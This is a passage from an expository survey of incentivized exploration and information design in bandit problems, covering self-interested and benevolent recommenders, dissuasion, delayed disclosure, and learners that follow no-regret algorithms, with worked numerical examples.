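The recommender can use hidden persuasion over many rounds by first collecting some results from arm 1 and then letting an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the arm in the rounds used for exploration. The recommender needs to check the condition on ε only once, at the start, because further evidence never lowers A. The users' regret is then at most the length of the initial phase plus 1/ε times the bandit algorithm's regret over the exploration rounds. For an algorithm whose regret grows with √T, this multiplies the guaranteed regret by about √(1/ε), which is 5.5 at ε = 0.033 and 1.7 at ε = 1/3.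 The method comes from *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015), which shows that it can convert any bandit algorithm into one whose advice users will follow, with a loss factor that depends only on the prior.

### Giving the recommender its own payoff

Hidden persuasion doesn't require the recommender to care about users. In Slivkins's analysis of a single round of exploration, the recommender earns 1 if the user pulls arm 2 and 0 otherwise. A shop that earns a commission on arm 2 has the same payoff, so within that round it has the same aim as a recommender that wants to learn about arm 2.

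Over many rounds the two recommenders' aims differ, because the first loses interest in arm 2 if it turns out to be bad. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2016) covers both. Its principal can maximise any payoff earned round by round, even one unrelated to the users' rewards. In its model, several users can also act in the same round and affect one another, as drivers on the same road do.

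Their analysis rests on explorable actions, which are those that some policy satisfying the obedience constraint recommends with positive probability in some round. With two independent arms, arm 2 is explorable if arm 1 might be worth less than m₂. It is explorable in the example, because arm 1 may be worth 0.2. If the bad version of arm 1 were worth 0.45 instead, every user would know that no result from arm 1 could justify a switch, and nobody would ever try arm 2. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, extend this to any number of independent arms. Under mild conditions, an arm with prior mean m is explorable exactly when each of the other arms, considered separately, has some chance of being worth less than m.

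If the arms are not independent, the test is whether results from arm 1 could ever make arm 2 look better. Slivkins gives an example where they cannot, because arm 1's lead over arm 2 is unrelated to arm 1's value, so pulling arm 1 reveals nothing about which arm is better. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao, Slivkins and colleagues, 2019) points out that when users differ in their tastes, some types of user may never take certain actions, whatever the recommender does and however long it has.

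None of these conditions depends on the recommender's payoff. A larger commission gives the recommender more reason to promote an arm, but it can't make users try an arm that a benevolent planner couldn't persuade them to explore.

Within this limit, the results of *Bayesian Exploration* are as good for a self-interested recommender as for a benevolent one. The recommender first explores every explorable action, then uses what it has learned to make the recommendations that give it the highest payoff among those users will still follow. Its total shortfall, compared with the best policy that satisfies the obedience constraint, stays below a constant when rewards are deterministic and grows only with the logarithm of T when they are noisy. In the long run, therefore, its average payoff per user approaches that of a persuader who knew from the beginning everything that users could be induced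 to reveal.

### The same constraint with two different aims

In the modified two-arm example, we compare how a benevolent recommender and one that earns 1 from each pull of arm 2 would treat each user. We assume that both can commit to a policy, that indifferent users follow advice, and that the line of users is long enough for a benevolent recommender to want to test arm 2 as soon as possible. User 1 pulls arm 1 in every case. The table shows how often later users pull arm 2, followed by their expected reward.

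| Policy | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0%; 0.50 | 0%; 0.50 | 0%; 0.50 |
| Full disclosure | 50%; 0.60 | 20%; 0.66 | 20%; 0.66 |
| Benevolent recommender | 75%; 0.50 | 55%; 0.58 | 40%; 0.70 |
| Recommender paid for arm 2 | 75%; 0.50 | 87.5%; 0.50 | 87.5%; 0.50 |

Both recommenders give user 2 the same advice. Both use the best single-round persuasion scheme, one to learn as much as possible and the other to sell as much as possible. After this round, arm 2 is still untested only in the quarter of cases where arm 1 is good and the recommender named arm 1.

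Both recommenders can finish exploring with user 3. Recommending arm 2 in all the untested cases lowers this user's expected reward by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, but recommending it in the cases where it has already proved better raises the expected reward by 0.18. With the benevolent recommender, user 3 keeps the net gain of 0.08. The recommender with a commission reduces that gain to zero by also recommending arm 2 in some cases where it knows that arm 1 is better.

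From user 4 onwards, both recommenders know the value of both arms, and their advice differs most. The benevolent recommender recommends arm 2 only when it is worth 1. The self-interested one also recommends it in those cases, which gives users an expected gain of 0.2 over always pulling arm 1. It then recommends arm 2 in cases where arm 1 is better, until the expected loss to users cancels that gain. It starts with the cases where users lose least, when arm 2 is worth nothing and arm 1 is worth 0.2. These have a probability of 0.3 and reduce the expected gain by 0.06. It uses up the remaining 0.14 by recommending arm 2 in some of the cases where arm 2 is worth nothing and arm 1 is worth 0.8. Users lose 0.8 in each of these, so they add a probability of 0.14/0.8 = 0.175. In total, it recommends arm 2 with probability 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.175 = 0.875.

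Exploration therefore increases this recommender's influence. It could get arm 2 pulled 75 per cent of the time when it knew only arm 1's value, but reaches 87.5 per cent when it knows both. It can now tell when arm 2 is good, and recommending it then benefits users enough to offset more bad recommendations. Over any number of users, its total earnings are only 1 less than 0.875 per user, and almost all of that shortfall comes from user 1.

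The two recommenders also differ in who gains and who loses compared with full disclosure. With the benevolent one, user 2 loses 0.10, user 3 loses 0.08, and every later user gains 0.04, so the total gains exceed the losses after five later users. With the recommender that earns a commission, user 2 loses 0.10, every later user loses 0.16, and only the recommender gains. Its users still do no worse than they would without advice, because each could ignore the message and expect 0.5 from arm 1. This holds whenever one user acts per round, but when several users interact in the same round, additional information can leave all of them worse off.

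A recommender with its own payoff does not always explore. If the commission were on arm 1, which users pull anyway, the recommender could earn the maximum by staying silent. Arm 2 would remain untested, and users would miss out on the extra 0.2 per person that a benevolent recommender would eventually deliver. Self-interest can lead to too little exploration or to biased use of what exploration reveals, depending on which arm pays the recommender.

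Both recommenders need to commit to a policy. A benevolent one would like to send user 2 to arm 2 in every untested case, but user 2 would refuse if they expected this. It is tempted to deviate only until it knows both arms, because from then on it wants to give each user the best advice, whereas a recommender with a commission is always tempted. Reputation may help the latter, since users keep arriving. *Persuading while Learning* (2024) cites work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, in which a long-lived sender without commitment faces a series of short-lived receivers and reputation can support the sender's best outcome. This requires later users to see something of how earlier advice turned out, which the users in Kremer and colleagues' model do not.

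Research on persuasion, which starts with a self-interested sender, has also studied the problem of many one-time users. In *Sequential Information Design* (2022), a sender with long-term interests advises a stream of short-sighted receivers whose actions change the situation that later receivers face. In each round the sender privately sees a new piece of information whose distribution does not depend on what receivers do, so it has something to reveal even if no one explores. *Markov Persuasion Processes* (Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption that the sender knows the receivers' rewards. Its algorithm learns these from partial feedback, and receivers would do better to ignore some of its early recommendations. The sender's total loss and the receivers' total loss from following such advice both grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

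### How many users it takes

A constant shortfall can still be very large. In the modified two-arm example, the recommender knows both arms after three users because users give arm 1 an even chance of being bad. If they put that chance at 1 per cent, then when arm 1 is good, the recommender could send user 2 to arm 2 only about once in 200 times.

Sellke and Slivkins study how many users a recommender needs before it has a given number of results from every arm, when the arms are independent and every recommendation must satisfy the obedience constraint. In typical cases, the required number of users grows polynomially with the number of arms but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs, meaning how narrowly the prior concentrates around each arm's expected value. Their lower bound applies to any policy that users would follow, so a recommender that earns a commission cannot get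 its first results any faster than a benevolent one.

The algorithm explores the arms in order, starting with the one that looks best in advance. For each new arm, it begins with a rare event, such as a long run of zero rewards from all the arms tried before. After such a run, even an unpromising arm is worth trying, so users who know this might have happened will accept a small amount of hidden exploration. Each time the recommender may have explored the arm, users have more reason to follow its recommendations of that arm. It can then explore more often, and the probability of exploration grows exponentially from a tiny starting value. If users hold strong beliefs, the starting event is rarer and the process takes longer.

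When users choose between a familiar arm and a new one, the less certain of their two beliefs determines how long exploration takes, so their confidence in an established product does little to slow the testing of a new rival. With three or more arms, two firmly held beliefs are enough to make the exploration time exponential again.

Once the recommender has enough results from each arm, it can switch to Thompson sampling. Without these results, users would not always follow its recommendations. At the start of the modified two-arm example, Thompson sampling would recommend arm 2 with probability 0.4, its prior chance of being the best arm, but a user who expects 0.5 from arm 1 would ignore that recommendation. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the expected benefit of following Thompson sampling never falls as data accumulates, and that after a fixed number of results per arm, the benefit is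 high enough for users to follow it. If all arms have the same prior mean, users will follow it from the first round. The recommender must fix the time of the switch in advance, because a switch that depended on the results could reveal them.

This second stage assumes a benevolent recommender, because Thompson sampling increasingly recommends the arm that is best for users. A recommender that earns a commission would instead use the biased scheme from the table. The first stage suits both kinds of recommender, and both could shorten it by paying some users to explore.

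When arms are related, the number of users the recommender needs also depends on which actions are available. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) studies actions described by d numbers, with rewards that are linear in those numbers. Sellke had earlier found that the first stage can take a number of users exponential in d when the available actions form a shape with corners. If the best action on prior beliefs is at a corner, a little new information doesn't change it, so users keep choosing it. If the actions form a ball, any new information shifts the best action slightly, and the recommender can build on these shifts. It then needs a number of users only polynomial in d, under mild conditions on the prior.

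### Users with other information or other beliefs

All these results assume that users know only what the recommender tells them, share a prior with it, and reason by Bayes's rule. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions, but in both the recommender still aims to give users high rewards.

Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, consider users with information that the recommender cannot see, such as a driver who has heard a traffic report. In one example, arm 1 is worth anything between 0 and 1, arm 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and each user has an even chance of privately seeing all past results. If arm 1 turns out to be worth more than 0.4, an informed user will refuse to try arm 2. The recommender cannot tell which users are informed, so it cannot recommend arm 2 without risking a refusal. A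 recommender limited to advice that every user would want to follow therefore never explores arm 2, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

Chakarov and colleagues get around this by allowing any message and assuming very little about how users respond. A user may pick any action that is not dominated, meaning no other action is at least as good in every situation consistent with what the user knows and better in at least one. This covers users who break ties unpredictably or have no single prior. In the example, suitable messages keep regret growing more slowly than T, even though recommendations alone cannot. Naming an arm is enough for a persuader when the learner is Bayesian and has no other information, but it is not always enough here. In some of their other examples with outside information, no messages work.

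*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) instead allows users to disagree about the arms, and the recommender does not need to know their beliefs. The paper builds on an observation by Kremer and colleagues that a user who has no idea of their place in line can expect the average user's reward. A benevolent planner maximises that average, so the user's interests do not conflict with the planner's.

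Ramalingam and colleagues generalise this using swap regret, which here measures how much more users could have gained in hindsight by replacing each recommended arm with the same alternative every time it was recommended. If swap regret is low on every possible sequence of rewards, then pulling arm 2 was close to the best choice over the rounds in which the recommender named it, taken together. A user told to pull arm 2 who does not know which of those rounds they are in can do little better than obey, whatever they believe about the arms. Users can have some idea of their place in the sequence, provided they are unsure of it by roughly more than the order of √T positions, for example by about 500 either way for someone around the 113,000th customer. They must also think that each arm has a reasonable chance of being best, and that rewards change slowly if at all. Following advice is then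 an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by deviating.

A recommender with a commission can't use this guarantee to keep its influence. In the two-arm example, users accept its bad advice because good advice in other states of the world balances it, weighted by a prior that everyone shares. Low swap regret on every sequence rules this out, because the advice has to be good in the state that actually occurs. If arm 1 is worth 0.8 and arm 2 is worth nothing, each recommendation of arm 2 adds 0.8 to the regret, so the recommender must almost always recommend arm 1. Over all four combinations of values, the long-run share of users who pull arm 2 falls from 87.5 per cent to 40 per cent, the same as with a benevolent recommender.

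## A patient learner who also learns from its own choices

Unlike a one-time user, a learner who stays for many rounds can gain from testing an arm itself, so the recommender's advice must be worth at least as much to the learner as its own test. But the learner can also give up on an arm, and then only the recommender can tell it whether it gave up too soon.

### Why a rational learner may abandon a good arm

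Suppose a learner chooses each round between a risky arm and a safe option that pays 0. The risky arm is either good, paying 1 on every pull, or bad, losing 1 on every pull, so one pull shows which it is. The learner thinks the arm is good with probability p.

A user with only one round pulls the arm if p is above 1/2. A learner with two rounds can pull once, then pull again only if the arm proves good. This earns 2 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if

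2p − (1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > 1/3.

With T rounds, the condition is p > 1/(T + 1), which is about 0.09 for ten rounds. A learner who plays forever but values each round 10 per cent less than the one before has the same stopping point as the ten-round learner. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, attribute the gap to the option value of learning, meaning that a test may lead to better choices later.

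If one pull is not conclusive, a run of bad luck can push the learner's belief in a good arm below the stopping point. The learner then switches to the safe option, which teaches it nothing about the risky arm, so its belief never recovers. Economists call this incomplete learning. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a shop that treats two possible prices as two arms may settle permanently on the less profitable one, even if it experiments optimally. The greedy rule fails in a similar way, but only because it ignores the value of further tests, whereas Rothschild's shop considers that value and stops testing because it is too small.

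The risk of abandoning a good arm depends on the kind of evidence the arm produces. Hörner and Skrzypacz compare an arm that occasionally produces a success, but only if it is good, with one that occasionally produces a breakdown, but only if it is bad. With the first arm, each day without a success lowers the learner's belief that the arm is good, and the learner eventually gives up unless a success arrives in time. With the second, each day without a breakdown raises that belief, so a learner who starts on a good arm never leaves it.

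A recommender who wants the learner to avoid the risky arm therefore doesn't have to convince it that the arm is bad. It only has to bring the learner's belief down to the stopping point, and a single message can do this for good, because the learner then collects no evidence that could change its mind. (A learner without a prior has no such belief to lower.)

### Talking a learner out of a risky arm

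*Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem over two rounds. The learner initially believes the risky arm is good with probability q. Each pull produces a win or a loss, which is both the learner's payoff and its evidence about the arm. The probability of a win is α_G if the arm is good and a lower α_L if it is bad. The average payoff from a pull is 1 if the arm is good and −c if it is bad. The safe option pays nothing and gives no information about the risky arm.

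The recommender knows the state and loses 1 every time the learner pulls the risky arm, whatever the state. Before the first round it commits to a messaging policy for both rounds. The learner knows this policy and maximises the sum of its two payoffs.

The main application is tax evasion. The learner is a taxpayer who doesn't know how likely the tax office is to catch evaders, and who can learn this by evading and seeing whether they get caught. D'Antoni and colleagues also mention a government that knows the odds on a slot machine and wants people to gamble less.

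The simple arm described above is the case where α_G = 1, α_L = 0 and c = 1. If q = 0.4, a one-time user without advice would not pull this arm. A learner with two rounds tests it, because 0.4 is above the stopping point of 1/3. On average, the learner loses 0.2 in round 1 and gains 0.4 in round 2, so it earns 0.2 in total from 1.4 pulls.

Suppose the recommender promises that if the learner takes the safe option in round 1 and the arm is good, it will reveal this before round 2 with probability 0.5. In every other case it will stay silent. A learner who waits has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of hearing that the arm is good, and then earns 1 from pulling it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2, the same as testing the arm. If the learner hears nothing, its belief that the arm is good falls to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and it takes the safe option again. Assuming that an indifferent learner does what the recommender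 prefers, the promise reduces the average number of pulls from 1.4 to 0.2 and leaves the learner's payoff unchanged.

No policy can do better, because the learner can always ignore the recommender and earn 0.2. A pull never earns more than 1 on average, so any policy must allow at least 0.2 pulls. The promise reaches this limit because the learner pulls the arm only when it knows the arm is good. If the learner sometimes pulled while unsure, the recommender would lose as much as from any other pull, but the learner would gain less than 1. D'Antoni and colleagues find that the best policy has this form in all the cases they study, with the recommender either revealing that the arm is good or leaving the learner doubtful enough not to pull it.

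The recommender could also reveal a good arm before round 1, but only with probability 1/4. The learner then has a 0.1 chance of hearing that the arm is good and pulling it twice, which again gives 0.2 pulls on average. If it hears nothing, its belief that the arm is good falls to 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, exactly the stopping point, so it never tests the arm. The averages match because the later promise reveals a good arm twice as often, but each revelation leads to only one pull.

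| Policy | Average pulls in two rounds | Learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Full disclosure before round 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reveal a good arm a quarter of the time before round 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reveal a good arm half the time before round 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The recommender favours the safe option here. The learner takes it in 30 per cent of rounds under silence, 60 per cent under full disclosure and 90 per cent under either selective policy. Influence is 60 percentage points relative to silence and 30 relative to full disclosure. As in one-round persuasion, the recommender gets the whole benefit of its information.

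The same calculation shows that this influence fades as the number of rounds grows. With ten rounds, the learner pulls the arm 4.6 times on average under silence and 4 times under full disclosure. The recommender can reduce this only to 3.4, because the learner can earn 3.4 by testing the arm itself. Its influence therefore falls to 12 percentage points relative to silence and 6 relative to full disclosure. However many rounds there are, the recommender prevents an average of 1.2 pulls relative to silence. With more rounds ahead, the learner gains more from its own test, so the recommender has to give up more information to prevent it.

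### Noisy results make timing and monitoring matter

When one pull reveals an arm's value, the recommender doesn't need to see what the learner does, because a later message tells a learner who has already pulled the arm nothing new. When results are noisy, a message can still inform the learner after a pull, so the recommender does need to see what the learner does.

Suppose each pull wins or loses 5/3. A good arm wins 80 per cent of the time and a bad arm 20 per cent, so their average payoffs are still 1 and −1. Let q be 0.5. Without advice, the learner pulls in round 1 and pulls again only if it wins. On average, it makes 1.5 pulls and earns 0.3.

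D'Antoni and colleagues distinguish three cases according to what the recommender's messages in round 2 can depend on.

If the recommender's messages can depend on the learner's action, it can withhold information from a learner who pulled. Let γ be the probability that it reveals a good arm before round 2. Waiting is worth 0.5γ and testing is worth 0.3, so γ must be at least 0.6 for the learner to wait. At γ = 0.6, the learner pulls 0.3 times on average, the lowest possible number.

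If the messages cannot depend on anything the learner did, a learner who tests the arm receives the message too and can combine it with its own result. The message helps when a good arm happened to lose in round 1, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The learner waits only if

0.5γ ≥ 0.3 + 0.1γ,

so γ has to rise to 0.75 and the average number of pulls to 0.375. The recommender does better by speaking before round 1, when it reveals a good arm a third of the time and otherwise brings the learner's belief down to the stopping point, now 0.4. This leads to 0.33 pulls. D'Antoni and colleagues prove that early disclosure is always best for a recommender in this position. An unconditional message in round 2 can't serve as a reward for waiting, since the learner gets it anyway.

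In the remaining case, the recommender sees results but not actions. A tax office, for example, may know who has been convicted but not who has evaded. The recommender then can't distinguish a learner who took the safe option from one who pulled the arm and won, so it can deny information only to learners with a recorded loss. It loses nothing from this limit in the example, because a learner who pulled and won would pull again even if the recommender then stayed silent, and a learner who lost gets no message. Testing is still worth 0.3, so the recommender can make the same promise as when it sees actions.

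Results are as good as actions for the recommender whenever a good arm wins at most half the time or the learner's initial belief is below a threshold, which is about 0.54 in the example. A more optimistic learner could gain by pulling in round 1 and then, if it won, also following the message.

A learner can also be too optimistic for a promise of later information to make it wait. If q is 0.7, testing the arm earns 0.9, while full disclosure in round 2 is worth only 0.7, so the recommender has to give some information at the start. If it can see actions, its best policy is to reveal a good arm before round 1 with an overall probability of 0.25. When it doesn't reveal one, the learner's belief falls to 0.6, and the recommender promises to disclose everything before round 2 if the learner waits.

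| Policy | When the recommender gives information | Average pulls, q = 0.5 | Average pulls, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Never | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Full disclosure | Before round 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Best policy if messages are unconditional | Before round 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Best policy if messages depend on results | Before round 2, and before round 1 if q is high | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Best policy if messages depend on actions | Before round 2, and before round 1 if q is high | 0.30 | 0.95 |

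At least with these numbers, monitoring has a larger effect on when the recommender should speak than on how much it can achieve. Even without monitoring, the recommender prevents most of the pulls it could prevent by watching every action.

In all three cases the learner pulls the arm only after the recommender has revealed that it is good. The learner therefore learns nothing from its own results and relies entirely on the recommender, even though it could experiment. The option to experiment still protects the learner because it sets the lowest payoff the learner will accept. Without that option, a learner who gave the simple arm a 0.4 chance of being good would never pull it, and the recommender would not have to tell it anything. A learner who misread its own results would put the wrong value on the option to experiment.

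D'Antoni and colleagues conclude that tax authorities should not disclose everything about enforcement at the outset. They suggest gradually giving information to people with clean records and withholding it from people with bad ones. This advice is awkward because the only news useful to a would-be evader is that enforcement is weak. An authority that followed the advice would sometimes have to tell compliant taxpayers that they could profit by evading, and would have to stop them from telling others. D'Antoni and colleagues leave open what happens when many people see the same message.

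### Keeping someone at a task

Other recommenders instead want to keep the learner from giving up. In Ely and Szydlowski (2020), *Moving the Goalposts*, an agent works on a task without knowing how long it will take. The principal knows, and wants the agent to work for as long as possible. Under its best policy, the principal first discloses information that makes the agent optimistic enough to start. If the task is difficult, the principal reveals this only once the agent is close enough to the end to keep going. The agent then finishes a task it would not have started had it known how difficult it was.

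A small example shows why the delay works. An agent gains 4 from completing a task and loses 1 for each day of work. An easy task takes two days, for a net gain of 2, and a difficult one takes five, for a net loss of 1. If the agent knows only that a task has an 80 per cent chance of being difficult, it expects to lose 0.4 and doesn't start. Under full disclosure it does only the easy tasks, so it works 0.4 days on average.

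Suppose instead that the principal identifies half of the difficult tasks at the start and otherwise says nothing. When the principal is silent, the chance that the task is difficult falls to two thirds, which makes starting just worthwhile. An agent who discovers after two days that its task is difficult has three days of work left for a reward of 4, so it continues. The average time worked rises to 2.4 days, while the agent's expected payoff is zero, as it would be without advice.

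In D'Antoni and colleagues' model, a recommender that wants the learner to refrain delays good news as a reward for waiting. Ely and Szydlowski's principal instead delays bad news until the agent's past effort has made stopping unattractive. Unlike D'Antoni and colleagues' learner, their agent learns about the task's difficulty only from the principal.

Delay does not help every principal. In Liu (2021), *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, the head of a laboratory knows how valuable a project would be to a postdoctoral researcher, and both can see when the project is finished. If the head delays disclosure, the researcher works until the disclosure date whatever the project is worth, but the head has to be more honest on that date, so more researchers with poor projects quit. The head therefore gains effort before the disclosure date and loses effort after it. If a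 project's duration is unrelated to its value, delay helps only a head who is less patient than the researcher, for example because of an approaching promotion review.

The result changes if valuable projects tend to finish sooner. The researcher then becomes more pessimistic with every month without success, and later disclosure always helps the head. For example, the head can reveal the truth just when the researcher is about to give up, so the researcher never abandons a valuable project.

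Delayed information can keep even a short-sighted person at work. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Ely in which a researcher stops working to check her email when the probability that a message has arrived exceeds one half. The first email takes an hour to arrive on average. Without any signal, she stops after 42 minutes. If her computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, she works for 60 minutes on average, because she knows there is nothing to read until then. If the beep comes 42 minutes after the email, she works for 102 minutes on average. Until she hears it, she knows only that no email had arrived 42 minutes earlier, so the probability that one is waiting never exceeds one half.

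Experimental evidence only partly supports these predictions. *Information disclosure in mitigating moral hazard* (2024) reports that delayed disclosure was better at keeping people working than immediate disclosure or silence, but only when immediate disclosure was not available.

### Stopping neither too early nor too late

Many advisers want an intermediate amount of effort. For example, a thesis supervisor may want a student to give a risky project a fair trial and then drop it. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) models this as a continuous-time bandit problem. The agent works on a risky project and can switch permanently to a safe alternative. Neither the agent nor the principal knows whether the project can succeed. If it can, a breakthrough arrives at a constant rate λ while the agent works on it. Only the principal knows whether a breakthrough would be worth a lot or a little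 to the agent.

Each party's preferred stopping time depends on p, the probability that the project can succeed, which falls as time passes without a breakthrough. If a breakthrough is worth y, the safe alternative is worth z and the discount rate is r, a party wants to stop when

λ·p·(y − z) = r·z.

The left side is the expected gain from working a moment longer, and the right side is the loss from delaying the safe alternative.

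Suppose a project has an even chance of being feasible, a breakthrough in a feasible project takes a year on average, and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. The safe alternative is worth 1 to each party. A breakthrough is worth 1.6 to the supervisor and either 1.3 or 2.1 to the student. The supervisor wants the student to stop after about 19 months without a breakthrough. A student who knew a breakthrough was worth 1.3 would stop after 8 months, and one who knew it was worth 2.1 would stop after 28. Even on the supervisor's schedule, the student abandons one feasible project in five, which is another case of incomplete learning.

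A student who gives the high value a probability of 0.375 expects 1.6 from a breakthrough and stops exactly when the supervisor wishes. If the student is slightly more optimistic, the supervisor does best to say nothing. If the student is much more optimistic, the supervisor sometimes reveals at the start that the value is high, and the student then works for the full 28 months. When the supervisor doesn't reveal this, the student becomes less hopeful and stops closer to month 19.

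A student who is too pessimistic needs encouragement, and Chen and Liu show that the supervisor never needs more than two disclosures. Before month 19, it tells some students with low-value projects to stop. Students who don't hear this become more confident and carry on. After month 19, it may tell all the remaining students with low-value projects, and some of those with high-value ones, to stop. Those who still hear nothing conclude that the value is high and work until month 28. The more pessimistic the student is initially, the more often the supervisor has to give the early warning. With a very pessimistic student, it has to promise complete honesty at an earlier date.

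The two disclosures constrain each other. The supervisor will struggle to stop the student later if it makes the student too hopeful early. If it offers too little information later, the student has less reason to continue to month 19.

Whether the supervisor should release the early warning all at once or gradually depends on how each side feels about an uncertain stopping date. Chen and Liu measure this by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′, which compares the curvature of a side's payoff with its slope. If the supervisor's coefficient is higher, the supervisor does best to fix a single date for the warning, even though it has to accept an earlier average stopping time. This holds when both sides discount the future equally. If the student is much less patient, the comparison can reverse for a while, and the supervisor should then spread the warning over an interval.

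### Promises about future information

These policies require more of the recommender than one-round persuasion does, because it may have to keep a promise after the learner has already acted on it. One example is the promise to reveal a good arm half the time before round 2. Once the learner has waited, its belief is still 0.4, which is too low for it to pull the arm in the last round without further news. A recommender free to reconsider would therefore say nothing, and a learner who foresaw this would test the arm in round 1.

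Early disclosure avoids the difficulty because the recommender has to commit only to how it chooses its first message. After that, it prefers to stay silent anyway. In the simple example, it loses nothing by being unable to make promises about round 2. In the noisy example with q = 0.5, the average number of pulls rises only from 0.30 to 0.33.

Chen and Liu's supervisor can lose more when it can commit to how it chooses its current message but not its later ones. This limit makes no difference with an optimistic student, because the supervisor's best policy was already a single disclosure at the start. With a pessimistic student, the supervisor can no longer carry out its best policy. In the equilibrium they describe, it releases bad news gradually, starting when the student would otherwise have quit, and at each moment gives just enough information to keep the student working.

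Persuasion can also fail completely. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) studies a salesperson who needs time to produce evidence and a buyer who can walk away at any moment. Each moment of the pitch lowers both their payoffs, and the salesperson cannot promise what evidence will come next. A buyer who expects to learn too little decides at once. A salesperson who knows this tries to make a quick sale with as little information as possible, which confirms the buyer's expectation.

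But a buyer who expects a useful pitch will wait through a pause instead of deciding, so the salesperson gains nothing by holding back. When the costs are small, such equilibria can give the salesperson almost as much as full commitment would, give the buyer almost all the information, or lead to anything in between.

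## Learners that follow no-regret algorithms

Every learner described so far reasons from a prior. A buyer who sits through a pause in a sales pitch does so because of what they expect to hear next. Many learners, especially software, have no such expectations. They record what happened after each kind of message and do what has worked.

This kind of learner responds only to the record, so a recommender doesn't need anyone to believe its promises. But the recommender creates part of that record, and with some learning rules it can build up a good record to profit from later.

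### Treating each message as a context

Suppose the state of arm 1 in the two-arm example now changes at random every round, as when a recruiter considers a new student each time. (If the state stayed the same, the learner could find it out by pulling the arm.) The learner knows neither the prior nor the recommender's payoffs. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner decides how it will respond to each possible message, using only its past rounds.
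2. The recommender picks a signalling scheme for this round, which the learner does not see.
3. The recommender observes the state and sends a message.
4. The learner pulls an arm, and both sides collect their payoffs.

The recommender is not committed to a scheme and can change it at any time. Commitment would make no difference to the learner, which never looks at the scheme, so cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion become the same problem.

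To the learner, a message is a context, meaning information that arrives before the choice. The simplest way to use contexts is to run a separate copy of a bandit algorithm for each one. One copy handles the rounds in which the message was "pull arm 2", and another handles the rest. An arm's average reward after a given message depends on the recommender's scheme, so each copy needs a stronger guarantee than the basic bandit problem requires. The guarantee has to hold for any sequence of rewards, including one that an opponent has chosen.

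Let s_t be the message in round t, a_t the arm the learner pulls, and v_t(a) the reward that arm a would have given. The learner's regret is

Reg(T) = max over d of E Σ_t [v_t(d(s_t)) − v_t(a_t)],

where d assigns one arm to each message. An algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the recommender does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes this as a lower bound on rationality, since a player who always makes the best response also has no regret.

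Some sensible rules do not guarantee no regret. Follow the leader, which is the greedy rule for a learner who sees every arm's reward, always picks the arm with the highest total so far. With two arms, an opponent can set the leading arm's reward to 0 and the other arm's to 1 in every round. The learner then earns nothing, while always picking either arm would have earned about half the maximum. Hartline shows that the same strategy works against every deterministic rule. It therefore also works against UCB, whose guarantee holds only when each arm's average reward stays fixed.

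No-regret algorithms randomise their choices so that an opponent cannot predict them exactly. Exponential weights gives each arm a weight that grows by a constant factor for every unit of reward, and picks each arm with probability proportional to its weight. With K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, its average regret over T rounds is at most 2√(ln K / T). Perturbed follow the leader adds a random amount to each arm's total reward and picks the arm with the highest result, so an opponent cannot tell exactly when the choice will change. Both algorithms require the learner to observe every arm's reward. EXP3 adapts exponential weights to bandit feedback by dividing each observed reward by the probability of having pulled that arm, which corrects for the rewards the learner did not observe. A learner that runs a separate bandit algorithm for each of M messages can keep its total regret on the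 order of √(KMT).

### Swap regret and mean-based learning

Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison. It is

SwapReg(T) = max over d of E Σ_t [v_t(d(s_t, a_t)) − v_t(a_t)],

where the replacement d can now depend on the arm the learner pulled as well as on the message. An investor might find that no single asset would have beaten their record over twenty years, and also that stocks would have done better in all the years when they held cash. This investor has no regret but does have swap regret.

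Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Roughly, the new algorithm runs one copy of the old one for each arm, and each copy ensures that no replacement for its arm would have done much better. Under bandit feedback, the best known bound on swap regret is of order K√(MT), which is larger than the bound on ordinary regret by a factor of √K.

The mean-based property describes how a learner behaves and makes no promise about how well it does. Let σ_t(a | s) be the total reward that arm a would have given in past rounds with message s. A learner is γ-mean-based if, whenever

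σ_t(a | s) < σ_t(a′ | s) − γT

for some other arm a′, it pulls arm a after message s with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. In other words, it rarely pulls an arm whose record after that message is clearly worse than another's.

| Learning rule | No-regret | Mean-based | No-swap-regret with three or more arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | No | Yes | No |
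| Exponential weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perturbed follow the leader | Yes | Yes | No |
| EXP3, suitably tuned | Yes | Yes | No |
| A no-regret rule after Blum and Mansour's conversion | Yes | No | Yes |

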